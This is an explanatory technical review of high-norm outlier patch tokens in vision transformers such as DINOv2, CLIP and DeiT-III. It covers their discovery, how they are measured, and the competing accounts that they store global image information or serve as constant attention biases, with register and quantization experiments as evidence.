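# High-norm outlier patch tokens in vision transformers: what they store and how they arise

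## Patch tokens, their norms and the discovery of the outliers

A vision transformer is a neural network that processes an image as a sequence of small square patches, each represented by an internal vector called a token. In many large vision transformers, a few of these tokens grow to roughly ten times the usual length, or norm, mostly on sky, walls and other plain background. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic description of these high-norm outliers. Other groups have since found them in networks trained quite differently, and they appeared again in the 7-billion-parameter model of *DINOv3* (2025) when its developers took no steps against them. Their existence is not disputed, but what they store and how they arise are still open questions.

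### From image to tokens

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and Kolesnikov, 2020) adapted the transformer, until then used mainly for text, to images. The model cuts an image of $H \times W$ pixels into $N = HW/P^2$ square patches of $P \times P$ pixels each. The largest DINOv2 model, which much of the research on outliers uses, has 14-pixel patches, so a 224 × 224 image yields 16 × 16 = 256 of them. Each patch is a list of 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 colour values, which a learned linear map turns into a vector of 1,536 numbers. This vector is called a patch token, and so is the updated version of it at every later stage of the network.

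Attention, the operation that mixes tokens, ignores their order. The network therefore adds a learned vector, called a position embedding, to each patch token to mark its place in the grid. It also adds a [CLS] token to the sequence that doesn't correspond to any patch. This token starts as the same learned vector for every image and accumulates information about the image as it passes through the layers. Its final value usually represents the whole image.

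The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, 40 of them in the largest DINOv2 model. Each layer holds an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Both blocks read a normalized copy of the tokens and add their output to the originals:

$$X \leftarrow X + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{LN}(X)), \qquad X \leftarrow X + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(X))$$

Here $X$ is the matrix whose rows are the token vectors, and LN is layer normalization. A token's vector, as it is updated from block to block, is called its residual stream. Blocks only add to it, so a very large contribution from one block stays until a later block adds its opposite.

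In the attention block, three learned linear maps turn each token into a query, a key and a value. With these stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the output is

$$Y = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $d$ is the width of the vectors. The dot product of token $i$'s query with token $j$'s key gives a score. Softmax exponentiates the scores in each row and divides them by their sum, which leaves positive weights that add up to 1, and token $i$ receives the average of all the value vectors under those weights. In practice each layer runs several such computations, called heads, side by side (24 heads of width 64 in the largest DINOv2 model).

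Two features of this formula matter for the outliers. First, the weights must add up to 1, so a token must still distribute its full attention weight even if no other token is relevant. Second, a token contributes its weight times its value vector to the others, so it can draw nearly all the attention in the image and still change almost nothing if its value vector is close to zero.

The MLP processes each token separately. Each of its hidden units, or neurons, takes the dot product of the normalized token and learned input weights, then applies a nonlinear function. The result, called the neuron's activation, scales a fixed output vector, and the MLP adds the sum of these scaled vectors to the token. A single neuron with a large activation and a long output vector can thus increase a token's norm considerably in one step.

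Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a token's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift to each dimension. This removes nearly all information about the token's norm, which is its Euclidean length, $\|x\| = \sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}$, so multiplying a token by ten barely changes what the next block computes from it. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) points out that in language models of this design, attention therefore depends mainly on the direction of a token's vector and hardly at all on its length. A large norm does not attract attention by itself, but it does make the token harder to change. The blocks compute their outputs from normalized inputs, so those outputs do not grow with the token's norm, and an update that would noticeably turn an ordinary vector barely turns one that is ten times as long.

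### The models, and how to read a token

Five training methods recur in the literature on outliers.

- DINO, by Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, uses no labels: a student network learns to match, from one crop of an image, the output of a teacher network on another crop, and the teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's.
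- DINOv2, which Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, trained on 142 million curated images, keeps that image-level objective and adds one for patches, in which the student sees an image with some patches masked and has to match the teacher's output at those places.
- CLIP and its open-source counterpart OpenCLIP train an image network and a text network together, so that an image and its own caption get similar vectors and mismatched pairs get dissimilar ones.
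- DeiT-III, by Touvron, Cord and Jégou (2022), in *DeiT III*, is a recipe for ordinary supervised training on the labelled images of ImageNet.
- MAE, by He, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, hides 75% of the patches and trains the network to reconstruct the missing pixels.

Each method's models come in several sizes. The labels are ViT-S (small), ViT-B (base), ViT-L (large), ViT-H (huge) and ViT-g (giant), and a number after a slash gives the patch width in pixels. DINOv2's ViT-g has 1.1 billion parameters, and Oquab's team distilled the smaller DINOv2 models from it instead of training them from scratch.

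Researchers mostly use linear probes to find out what a token contains. They run images through the trained network, store the vector of one token per image, and fit a linear classifier or regressor to predict a property such as the class of the image, the position of the patch or the colours of its pixels. The network's weights stay frozen, so the probe's accuracy on new images measures how well a linear map can predict that property from the token. Caron's group describes the same procedure as a standard test of self-supervised features. However, a probe can find information that the network itself never uses, and this limit becomes important in arguments about the outliers.

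### A method that should have worked

The outliers came to light through a failure. Siméoni, Puy and colleagues (2021), in *Localizing Objects with Self-Supervised Transformers and no Labels*, had built LOST, a method that finds an object in a single image without any annotation. LOST takes the key $f_p$ of every patch $p$ from the last attention layer of a DINO model and counts how many patches $q$ resemble it:

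$$d_p = \#\{\,q : f_p^\top f_q \ge 0\,\}$$

LOST takes the patch with the smallest count as the seed. This assumes that background covers more of the picture than any one object and that background patches resemble one another, so a patch that resembles few others probably lies on an object. LOST then adds the patches that correlate with the seed from among the 100 or so with the lowest counts. It marks every patch that on average correlates positively with this group and draws a box around the connected region of marked patches that contains the seed.

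The usual score, CorLoc, is the percentage of images in which the predicted box and a labelled object's box share more than half of their combined area. On PASCAL VOC 2007, LOST scored 61.9 with a small DINO model, but only 42.0 and 33.5 with two convolutional networks trained on labels.

DINOv2, the successor to DINO, was better by most measures. Simple linear models on its frozen features did well at segmentation and depth estimation, both of which depend on good patch tokens. Yet when Darcet and colleagues ran LOST on it, the score was 35.3, about the same as for supervised networks. The comparison with DINO is not controlled, since the DINOv2 model was a ViT-L that they had trained on ImageNet-22k and the DINO model was a much smaller ViT-S. But size alone is unlikely to explain the low score, because moving from ViT-S to ViT-B within DINO had lowered the LOST score by less than two points.

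The attention maps, which show on the image grid how much weight the [CLS] token gives each patch in the last layer, suggested what was wrong. In DINO, the bright areas follow the outlines of objects, which had made the model popular for this sort of work. The DINOv2 maps had isolated bright spots in the background. The OpenCLIP and DeiT-III maps had them too, so DINO, rather than DINOv2, appeared to be the exception.

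Such spots could mislead LOST into treating background patches as parts of an object, because the method looks for patches whose vectors resemble few others in the image. But a LOST score doesn't reliably show whether a model has outliers. OpenCLIP had them too and still scored 38.8, the best of the three newer models. For OpenCLIP, Darcet and colleagues had used the value vectors instead of the keys, and the spots were plainly visible in its keys and queries but missing from its values.

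### Measuring the norms

The odd patches had much longer vectors at the output of the network than the other patches did. In DINOv2 ViT-g, most patch tokens had norms between 0 and 100, but a small group had far larger norms, and the distribution over a small set of images was clearly bimodal. A DINO ViT-B had no such group. Darcet and colleagues picked a cutoff of 150 by hand and found 2.37% of tokens above it, which would be about six tokens in an image of 256 patches.

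With two well-separated humps, the exact cutoff makes little difference. But as Darcet and colleagues note, the same cutoff does not carry over to other models, whose norms can have a different scale. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments on more models and, for their probes, counted the top 2% of norms in each model as outliers. This relative rule makes models comparable, but it finds "outliers" in every network, including DINOv2 ViT-S, which they report has none. Interpreting a result about the top 2% therefore requires first checking whether the model's norm distribution has a second hump.

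### Artifacts, outliers, sinks and massive activations

Researchers use four terms for things that often coincide, and treating them as one causes much confusion. An artifact is a visibly anomalous spot in a map of attention or norms. An outlier token is a patch token with a norm far above the others in the same model. An attention sink is a token that receives a disproportionate share of attention from many other tokens. A massive activation is an extremely large value in one of a few fixed dimensions of a token's vector.

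Darcet and colleagues used "artifact" and "outlier" as synonyms. This was harmless for DINOv2 ViT-g, where they did most of their analysis, because its attention and norm maps look nearly identical. But Baxevanakis and colleagues found that the two maps can differ in DINOv2 ViT-L, where some images have a dominant bright spot in the attention map but no matching high-norm token. They call the token behind such a spot a high-attention token.

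The overlap between outliers and attention sinks depends on the model and on how the two are defined. *SinkPruner* (2026), a method for discarding redundant image tokens in multimodal language models, reports from a set of example images that spikes in [CLS] attention consistently fall on high-norm tokens in the vision encoder it examines. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) defines a sink as a token that receives more attention from [CLS] than [CLS] gives to itself, and found that some of the highest-norm tokens are not sinks. It also found tokens that stay inconspicuous while the original outliers are present but can become massive in their place once those are gone. Confusingly, it uses the name "artifact tokens" only for these dormant tokens.

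A single massive activation can give a token a high norm, since one coordinate of 200 makes the norm at least 200. But a token can also have a high norm without any massive activation, because length can build up across many dimensions. In a vector of 1,536 numbers, a value of 4 in every position gives a norm of about 157, which is above the cutoff for ViT-g. Resetting a few huge coordinates therefore need not have the same effect as removing a whole token.

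Massive activations and sinks also don't have to occur together, at least in language models. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) attributes their co-occurrence largely to normalizing tokens before each block, and reports that removing this design choice decouples them. Vision transformers such as DINO also normalize there, so the result may apply to them, but the experiments were on text. For models that combine images and text, *Mind the Spike* (2026) distinguishes sinks that begin as high-norm tokens in the vision transformer from sinks that the language model creates later. A "visual attention sink" in that literature may therefore be unrelated to the tokens Darcet and colleagues found.

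### Two disputes

The older disagreement is about what the outlier tokens store. Darcet and colleagues found that a linear probe classifies an image much more accurately from an outlier than from an ordinary patch token. They concluded that the network discards the contents of a redundant patch and uses its token to store information about the whole image. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024), which also examined vision transformers, found that the extreme values in these models barely change between images, and interpreted them as constant biases. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) adopts this interpretation and describes the outlier patches as implicit bias terms that stabilize attention.

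A vector that is identical for every image contains no information about any particular image, so the two views are incompatible in their pure forms. But a token could also consist of a large constant part and a small part that varies with the image. A probe might be able to read the varying part even though the constant part dominates the norm. The disagreement is then about how much image-specific information the token contains and whether later layers use it.

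The other dispute is over what causes the outlier tokens. Darcet and colleagues could not determine which aspects of training were responsible, and in 2026 Baxevanakis and colleagues still called the cause an open question, although several explanations existed by then. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the outliers to fewer than ten neurons in an MLP, after which the norms jump and the attention sinks appear. Another account uses only the weights and derives the outliers from the direction that a linear approximation of the layers stretches most. A third attributes them to competition between tokens. These accounts explain the outliers at different levels, and the weights could well stretch that direction through a few neurons. Whether the accounts compete depends on whether they identify the same patches, in the same layers and the same models.

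## The view that outlier tokens store information about the whole image

Darcet and colleagues proposed that a vision transformer that is large enough and has trained for long enough learns to recognize patches with redundant content and uses their tokens to "store, process and retrieve" information about the whole image. For example, overwriting the token for a patch of clear sky surrounded by more clear sky would lose little, because the neighbouring patches show the same thing, and would give the network a place for information that belongs to no single patch. Consistent with this hypothesis, outliers tend to fall on patches that closely resemble their neighbours.

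This would need only standard transformer operations. The token stores information by attending to tokens elsewhere in the image and adding their weighted value vectors to its own residual stream. The MLPs in the following layers process the mixture. Other tokens, above all [CLS], retrieve the result by attending to the outlier and receiving its value vector. *DINOv3*, which shares authors with the original paper, emphasizes this last step and describes the role of the outliers as internal communication between the patches and [CLS].

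The term "register" comes from computer hardware, where a processor's registers are small storage slots that hold intermediate results between instructions, separately from the program's input and output. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* summarizes the storage view as a global memory that emerges in the network and works like a CPU's registers. The analogy is loose in that a processor has fixed registers that a program addresses by name, whereas the transformer would have to identify spare patches to use as registers in each new image.

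Darcet and colleagues saw no artifacts in a large MAE model, an exception that also fits the hypothesis. They suspect this is because the model's training loss covers only individual patches and never requires the network to gather information about the whole image.

### What the outliers have lost

If the network overwrites redundant patch information in outlier tokens, these tokens should contain less information about their own patches than normal tokens do about theirs. Darcet and colleagues tested this with two linear probes on the output tokens of DINOv2 ViT-g, using the norm cutoff of 150 to separate outliers from normal tokens.

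The first probe predicted each patch's position in the grid. Every patch token starts out with this information in its position embedding, so if a probe cannot recover it at the end, that suggests the layers in between have erased it or made it hard to recover. The probe found the exact position of 41.7% of the normal tokens but only 22.8% of the outliers. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.79 patches for normal tokens and 5.09 for outliers, or about 1.4 and 6.6 patches if only wrong predictions are counted. The wrong predictions for normal tokens were usually next to the correct patch, while those for outliers were often in a different part of the image.

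The second probe reconstructed the pixels of the patch, with an error of 18.38 for normal tokens and 25.23 for outliers. This is stronger evidence that outliers lose local content than the size of the gap alone, because outliers mostly lie on plain background. A single colour nearly reproduces a patch of sky, so outliers should have had the lower error if they had kept their local content.

These results call for some caution. By their description, Darcet and colleagues fitted one model per task to all patch tokens, of which only about 2% are outliers. Such a probe is tuned to normal tokens and could miss local information that outliers hold in some other direction of the vector. The outliers' position score of 22.8% is also far better than chance, so they may still hold some information about their position. Part of that score may come from where outliers occur, however. They are more common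 near the border of the image, and at some grid positions more than 20% of tokens exceeded the cutoff in the official DINOv2 model. A probe can therefore make a better guess about a token's position just by detecting that it is an outlier.

### Classifying an image from one token

The more surprising result is that the outliers have gained information about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues ran the images of 14 classification datasets through DINOv2 ViT-g and represented each image by a single patch token, chosen at random from either the outliers or the normal tokens. They trained a logistic regression classifier to predict the image's class from that token, and did the same with the [CLS] token for comparison. The table gives the accuracy in per cent for eight of the datasets.

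| Dataset | Classes | Normal token | Outlier token | [CLS] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | car models | 10.8 | 85.2 | 91.5 |
| CUB | bird species | 18.6 | 84.9 | 91.3 |
| Aircraft | aircraft variants | 17.1 | 79.1 | 87.3 |
| SUN397 | scenes | 37.7 | 78.5 | 78.6 |
| Caltech-101 | objects | 73.2 | 97.6 | 96.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | objects | 97.1 | 99.3 | 99.4 |
| ImageNet | objects | 65.8 | 69.0 | 86.0 |
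| Places205 | scenes | 53.1 | 55.1 | 66.4 |

The Aircraft result would be very hard to explain if an outlier token stored information only about its own patch. That patch probably shows sky or tarmac, yet a linear classifier identifies the aircraft variant from the token 79.1% of the time. With a normal token, which may well lie on the aircraft itself, accuracy is 17.1%. Accuracy varies with the random choice of token, but the standard deviation was only 0.5 points on Aircraft and 2.1 points for outliers on CUB, while the gaps between outlier and normal tokens were more than 60 points.

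The gap between outlier and normal tokens ranges from 74 points on Cars to 2 on Places205. It is small on CIFAR-10 because normal tokens already score close to 100%. A fairer measure is how much of the difference in score between normal tokens and [CLS] the outliers cover. They cover at least 88% of it on 12 of the 14 datasets, and score slightly higher than [CLS] on Caltech-101 and PASCAL VOC. On ImageNet and Places205 they cover only about 15%.

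The normal tokens explain some of this. By the last layer, attention has mixed every patch with the rest of the image, so normal tokens also contain global information. A single random one is enough to pick the right one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes 65.8% of the time, though normal tokens apparently lack the kind of detail that distinguishes one car model from another. This can't fully explain the results, because on ImageNet the outliers also fall 17 points short of [CLS]. The type of image doesn't explain them either. SUN397 and Places205 both consist of scenes, but outliers match [CLS] on SUN397 and barely beat normal tokens on Places205.

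ImageNet and Places205 are by far the largest of the 14 datasets, so the way the probes were fitted may affect their results. When Baxevanakis and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test with 200,000 training images, they got nearly the same score for outliers (68.3%) but only 50.0% for normal tokens, a gap of 18 points instead of 3. Darcet and colleagues don't explain why the large and small datasets differ. The finding that outliers contain a lot of information about the image still holds, but we can safely say they contain much more than normal tokens only for the smaller datasets.

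### Moving the outliers into a register

If the network overwrites patch tokens because it has no spare tokens to store information in, adding some should stop the overwriting. Darcet and colleagues tested this by training models with extra learned tokens in the input, which they called registers. Registers don't correspond to any patch. They pass through all the layers with the other tokens, and the model discards them at the end.

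The DINOv2, OpenCLIP and DeiT-III models trained with registers had no patch tokens with outlying norms. A single register was enough to remove the visible artifacts from the DINOv2 attention maps. In a DINOv2 model with four registers, all the high-norm tokens were registers.

The register also scored nearly as well on the probe as the outliers had. In a model trained without registers, outlier patches scored 73.3% on Aircraft. (This is lower than the figure in the table because the comparison uses different models.) The model with one register had no outlier patches left, and its register scored 71.1%. Scores for the other tokens hardly changed. Normal patches went from 15.5% to 14.5% and [CLS] from 84.6% to 85.2%. Local information was also little affected. Between a model with no registers and one with four, the position probe's accuracy on non-outlier patches went from 66.3% to 65.8%,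 and the reconstruction error from 15.9 to 16.0. Darcet and colleagues concluded that registers isolate a behaviour the network already had rather than create a new one.

The hypothesis also implies that models without registers should do worse on tasks that need local detail, since the overwritten patches are of no use for them. With registers, DINOv2's score rose from 35.3 to 55.4 with LOST, the object discovery method that had failed on it, and from 46.6 to 47.9 with a linear segmentation model on the ADE20k dataset. Registers do not always improve scores, however. OpenCLIP's LOST score fell slightly, from 38.8 to 37.1, and *DINOv3* reports that a model with 7 billion parameters scored 53.2 on ADE20k without registers and 53.0 with four, although the registers did remove the outliers.

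Any theory on which the network needs a spare token, even just to hold a constant vector, predicts that registers will replace the outlier patches, so the disappearance of those patches does not by itself favour the storage view. More specific evidence is that the probe score moved to the registers along with the high norm. No training loss applies to a register's output, so training can shape its content only through the tokens that attend to it, which suggests that the content is useful to them. However, a register goes through the same weights as [CLS], and Darcet and colleagues found that, like [CLS], it spreads its attention over large areas of the image. A token that works in this way could pick up the class of the image as a by-product.

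Later work on trained registers suggests what this global information might be. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) broke down the internal representations of a DINO model into concepts and found a group that is active only on registers. These concepts correspond to lighting, motion blur, reflections, lens effects and artistic style, and none corresponds to a particular kind of object. In *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026) tested how well a linear model predicts an image's average colour from DINOv2 tokens. The model explained 57% of the variance using all the patch tokens, and 66% when four registers were added. Adding registers shuffled between images brought no such gain, so the registers contribute information specific to the image. A decoder given only the registers recovered some of an image's colour and texture but lost most of its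 objects and layout.

This can be reconciled with a register that identifies aircraft variants, because the concepts in *Into the Rabbit Hull* are only those that registers do not share with other tokens, and a classifier needs much less information about an object than a decoder that has to redraw it. Some designers now deliberately use registers as memory. *VGGT-Ω* (2026), a model for sequences of images, gives each frame its own registers and uses them to collect global information and exchange it between frames. This shows that registers can store global information in a network designed for that purpose, but it does not show that outlier patches do so in networks without that design.

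### Memory tokens in machine translation

The idea of using extra tokens as memory came from work on text, before the outliers were discovered. In *Memory Transformer*, Burtsev, Peganov and colleagues (2020) placed 10 or 20 learned memory tokens in front of the input sentence. They argued that an ordinary transformer has to keep information about the whole sequence in the same vectors as information about individual words, which blurs the global information and makes it harder to access. In German-to-English translation, a six-layer model's score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, rose from 24.65 without memory tokens to 25.07 with 10 and 25.58 with 20.

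The attention maps roughly matched the sequence that the storage hypothesis requires. In the first encoder layers, memory tokens attended to words, which Burtsev and colleagues interpret as writing to memory. In later encoder layers, the memory tokens attended mainly to one another, and during translation the decoder attended to them, which resembles reading from memory. *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) treats these tokens and the registers of vision models as the same mechanism. Darcet and colleagues added the claim that large vision transformers build such a memory without being given dedicated tokens, using dispensable patches instead.

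Burtsev and colleagues also went beyond reading attention maps by removing the memory tokens from the trained models. The score fell from 25.07 to 11.75 for the model with ten memory tokens, and from 25.58 to 3.87 for the model with 20. The models clearly depended on having the tokens, but it is less clear that they depended on what the tokens contained. Adding ten extra memory tokens to the model trained with ten lowered its score to 12.39, almost as low as removing all of them. A network may simply perform badly when its input differs from the input it was trained on, and tests that delete outliers from vision transformers face the same problem.

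### What the hypothesis predicts and what a probe can test

If outlier tokens store information about the whole image, their vectors must vary with the image's content, and later layers must use this variation. Deleting an outlier should then harm the output, and so should replacing it with an outlier from another image, which would preserve the large norm and any constant part of the vector but supply information about the wrong image.

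The classification probe supports the claim that outlier tokens contain information about the whole image, but it doesn't test whether the network uses that information. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that because researchers fit a probe after the network is trained, its accuracy shows a correlation between a representation and a property, not whether the network's predictions depend on that property. In one experiment Belinkov describes, probes could recover a property that was no help in the network's training task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that such information may be left over from earlier processing. In the middle layers, an outlier could likewise collect information about the image that no other token ever uses.

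Only interventions on the network can settle this, and the early evidence is mixed. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, found that in the last layer of the giant DINOv2 with registers, [CLS] draws mainly on the registers, as the "retrieve" part of the hypothesis requires. Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, report that removing features of high-norm patch tokens changed almost nothing, but they worked with DINOv2 ViT-S, the model in which Baxevanakis and colleagues found no real outliers. The outliers are also absent from OpenCLIP's value vectors, which raises a doubt because values are what other tokens receive. Darcet and colleagues inferred that the value projection filters the outliers out, and they left the matter for future work.

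The storage hypothesis also doesn't explain why outlier tokens have such high norms. A token doesn't need a norm ten times that of the tokens around it to store information. If anything, the high norm is a disadvantage, because it makes the token harder for later layers to update.

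## The view that outlier tokens are constant biases for attention

A competing view starts from the high norm, which the storage hypothesis does not explain. It holds that an outlier token is almost the same vector in every image and serves the attention mechanism rather than storing information. On this view, other tokens attend to it because its value vector adds either almost nothing or a fixed amount to them. It would work like the constant $b$ in a linear layer $y = Wx + b$, which shifts the output by the same amount for every input.

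### Doing nothing under softmax

A token's attention weights in a head must add up to 1, even when nothing in the image is relevant to that head. Suppose a head responds to wheels and an image of four patches contains none. Patches A, B and C have the value vectors (4, 0), (0, 4) and (2, 2), and patch D, which shows sky, has (2, −2). If all the scores are 0, each patch gets a quarter of the weight. The head then adds (2, 1) to every token, although this vector has nothing to do with wheels.

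If D becomes an outlier with a score of 6 and a value vector of (0.1, 0), it gets 403/406 of the weight, since $e^6 \approx 403$ and $e^0 = 1$. The head's output shrinks to about a twentieth of its former length. The last row of the table shows the case where A does contain a wheel and gets a score of 10.

| Case | Weight on A | Weight on B and C | Weight on D | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outlier, no wheel | 25% | 25% each | 25% | (2.00, 1.00) |
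| D is an outlier, no wheel | 0.2% | 0.2% each | 99.3% | (0.11, 0.01) |
| D is an outlier, wheel in A | 98.2% | under 0.01% each | 1.8% | (3.93, 0.00) |

The outlier absorbs the attention when nothing else matches and has little effect when something does. If its value vector were (1, 1), the head would instead add about (1, 1) to every token whenever there is no wheel. This addition is a constant bias, and when the constant is close to zero, the head does almost nothing.

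The first row also shows that without such a default, the head adds the same vector to all the tokens, which makes them more alike. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* argues that in language models, sinks and massive activations together prevent this kind of excessive mixing.

The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* describes the sum-to-one constraint as a widely discussed explanation of sinks and lists background patches as the typical sinks of vision transformers. It defines sinks partly by their low information content, so its classification of these patches as sinks is not independent evidence that their tokens contain nothing useful.

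### From BERT to a small vision transformer

Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, came to this explanation while working on the problem that outliers cause when a network's activations are stored as 8-bit integers. This format saves memory and time but allows only 256 different values. A single huge activation widens the range those values must cover, so the differences between ordinary activations disappear in the rounding.

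They first searched BERT, a language model with 109 million parameters, for activations more than six standard deviations from the mean. Over 97% of these occurred at full stops, commas and the special token that separates sentences. In the attention head they examined most closely, nearly all the attention often went to these tokens. These tokens had small value vectors, so the head left the other tokens almost unchanged. In other examples, the head also gave some attention to words, and so updated only some of the tokens.

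A ViT-S/16 trained on ImageNet showed a similar pattern. The extreme activations in layer 11 fell mostly on uninformative patches, such as background, and a head in layer 12 gave most of its attention to the same patches. On average, these patches had clearly smaller value vectors than the rest, though not as close to zero as in BERT. Bondarenko and colleagues suggest that the model may have been too small, or trained too briefly, for the values to shrink further. According to the *Supplementary materials for Quantizable Transformers* (2023), over 99% of the extreme activations occurred in ten dimensions, and the activations were concentrated near the image borders, where Darcet and colleagues also found more outliers. The two groups' findings do not match exactly, because Bondarenko's group looked for extreme single activations rather than high-norm tokens.

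Their explanation of why the activations become so large has two parts. One is that softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero. Against 255 other patches with a score of 0, a sink needs a score of 10.1 to get 99% of the weight and 12.4 to get 99.9%. Each further tenfold reduction in the remaining weight requires another 2.3, and no finite score is enough for 100%. There is therefore always some pressure to increase the gap in scores, and the extreme activations should keep growing as training continues.

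The other part is layer normalization, which rescales every token before attention. The preceding MLP has to produce a very large value for a large gap between scores to remain after this rescaling. The appendix of *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* shows that in two language models, the few huge values determine the divisor, so everything else shrinks towards zero and the normalized vectors of different sink tokens become extremely similar.

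For example, if a token has 1,024 coordinates of about ±1 and one of them rises to 200, the standard deviation goes from 1 to about 6.3. After normalization, the large coordinate is about 32 and the others are about ±0.16. The next block therefore receives nearly the same vector whatever the patch shows. On this view, the high norm serves to hide the token's own content and make its key and value nearly constant, whereas the storage hypothesis gives the high norm no function. The content is still present in this example, but at about a sixth of its usual strength.

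### Letting heads do nothing directly

If heads need extreme activations in order to do nothing, another way of doing nothing should make the activations unnecessary. Bondarenko and colleagues tested this by training models with either of two changes. Clipped softmax stretches the attention weights slightly and cuts them off at 0 and 1,

$$\mathrm{clip}\big((\zeta-\gamma)\,\mathrm{softmax}(x)+\gamma,\;0,\;1\big),$$

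so that a negative $\gamma$ allows weights of exactly zero. Gated attention multiplies a head's output for each token by a learned number between 0 and 1, which can switch the update off.

In BERT, the largest activation fell from 735 to 21.5 with clipped softmax and to 39.2 with gated attention, with no loss in performance. In the vision transformer, it fell from 359 to 73.7 with clipped softmax and to 79.8 with gated attention. But these vision models also had an extra layer normalization right after the patch embedding. The *Supplementary materials for Quantizable Transformers* make it possible to separate its effect from that of the attention changes.

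| ViT-S/16 | Extra normalization | Largest activation | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | no | 358.5 | 80.75% |
| Clipped softmax | no | 69.3 | 80.24% |
| Gated attention | no | 86.0 | 80.62% |
| Standard attention | yes | 81.1 | 80.98% |
| Clipped softmax | yes | 73.7 | 80.89% |
| Gated attention | yes | 79.8 | 81.01% |

Without the extra normalization, both changes reduce the largest activation by a factor of four or five, as expected from the argument, and lower accuracy slightly. But the normalization alone works about as well, without giving the heads a new way to do nothing. Bondarenko's group noticed that distinct outliers in this model already arise at the patch embedding, before any attention. So the sum-to-one constraint can't be the only source of the large values here.

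A comparison of clipping settings gives the argument somewhat more specific support. In shorter training runs, the largest activation was 426 in the standard model and changed little, to between 377 and 420, when attention weights could reach exactly 1. It fell to 99 when weights could reach exactly 0 with $\gamma = -0.003$. This effect was erratic, however, and with $\gamma = -0.01$ the largest activation was 391.

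### Replacing the extreme values with their means

Section 5 of *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* covers the larger models in which outliers are best known. Mingjie Sun's group examined individual activations in the second-to-last layer of the ViT-L models of CLIP, DINOv2 and MAE. CLIP and DINOv2 each had fewer than four massive activations, always in the same dimensions but on patches that varied from image to image. Across 1,000 images, the values of these activations stayed close to their mean.

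MAE had no outlier tokens, but one dimension was large in all of its tokens. This can't produce an attention sink, because it raises all of a query's attention scores about equally, and softmax depends only on the differences between them.

The group then changed the two largest activations in CLIP ViT-L at layer 13, where they first appear, and measured how well the model classified ImageNet images without further training. Accuracy fell from 75.5% to 59.8% when both activations were set to zero, but stayed at 75.5% when each was set to its mean over many images. For this task, the model therefore depends heavily on the two activations being large, but not on how they vary between images.

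This shows that the massive activations are constant, but not that the whole outlier token is. The intervention left the token's other 1,022 coordinates unchanged, and those could hold information about the image.

In the giant DINOv2 with four registers, the massive activations appeared only in register 3, which also received most of the [CLS] token's attention in the last layer. In a second experiment, Mingjie Sun's group replaced the entire vectors of all four registers, at the output of every layer, with their means over 10,000 training images. This removed everything the registers had gathered about the particular image, but ImageNet accuracy stayed at 87.0%. In the three smaller models, it changed by at most 0.2 points. The same replacement made no difference in three MAE models with one register-like token.

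The group concluded that registers are learned biases, contrary to Darcet and colleagues' proposal that they collect global information. This is hard to dispute for ImageNet classification, but registers could still contain information that the task does not require or that [CLS] already gets elsewhere. The experiment also used networks trained with registers, so applying its result to outlier patches assumes that registers took over the patches' function unchanged.

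### A bias that belongs to no token

If outliers are biases, the network could have the bias without the token. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* gives each attention head an extra learned key $k'$ and value $v'$, which are the same for every input:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V;k',v')=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,[\,K^\top\;\;k'\,]}{\sqrt{d}}\right)\begin{bmatrix}V\\ v'^\top\end{bmatrix}$$

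Let $w_i$ be the weight that token $i$ gives to the extra key, and $\hat y_i$ the output it would have received from ordinary attention. The new output is then

$$y_i=(1-w_i)\,\hat y_i+w_i\,v'.$$

The name "bias" is slightly misleading because the extra key also works as a gate. The vector $v'$ is constant, but how much of it a token receives depends on the token's query, and the more it receives, the less it takes from the rest of the image.

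Mingjie Sun's group trained GPT-2, a small language model, with and without these extra vectors. Both versions performed equally well, but the one with these explicit biases had no massive activations and put most of its attention on $k'$. Adding only a learned $v'$ to the attention output did not remove the massive activations, which suggests that the gate matters as well as the constant.

Setting both $k'$ and $v'$ to zero did not work either, although it lets a head produce an output close to zero. *From Attention to Activation* proposes this change as a remedy for attention sinks in language models, but attributes the large activations mainly to adaptive optimizers such as Adam. *Anatomy of Massive Activations and Attention Sinks* also separates the two, describing massive activations as implicit parameters that persist across layers and sinks as adjusting the output of individual heads.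 On these accounts, a head's need to output almost nothing might explain why tokens attend to an outlier, but not why the outlier's norm is so large.

In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues ran a vision version of the GPT-2 experiment on a pretrained OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, without further training. They first switched off the few neurons that, by their account, create the outliers, and zero-shot ImageNet accuracy fell from 71.3% to 55.6%. They then gave every attention head a fixed extra key and value. To obtain these, they had moved the outlier onto an added token and averaged that token's keys and values over 1,000 images. Accuracy returned to 71.3%, no layer had high-norm tokens, and the attention maps were free of artifacts.

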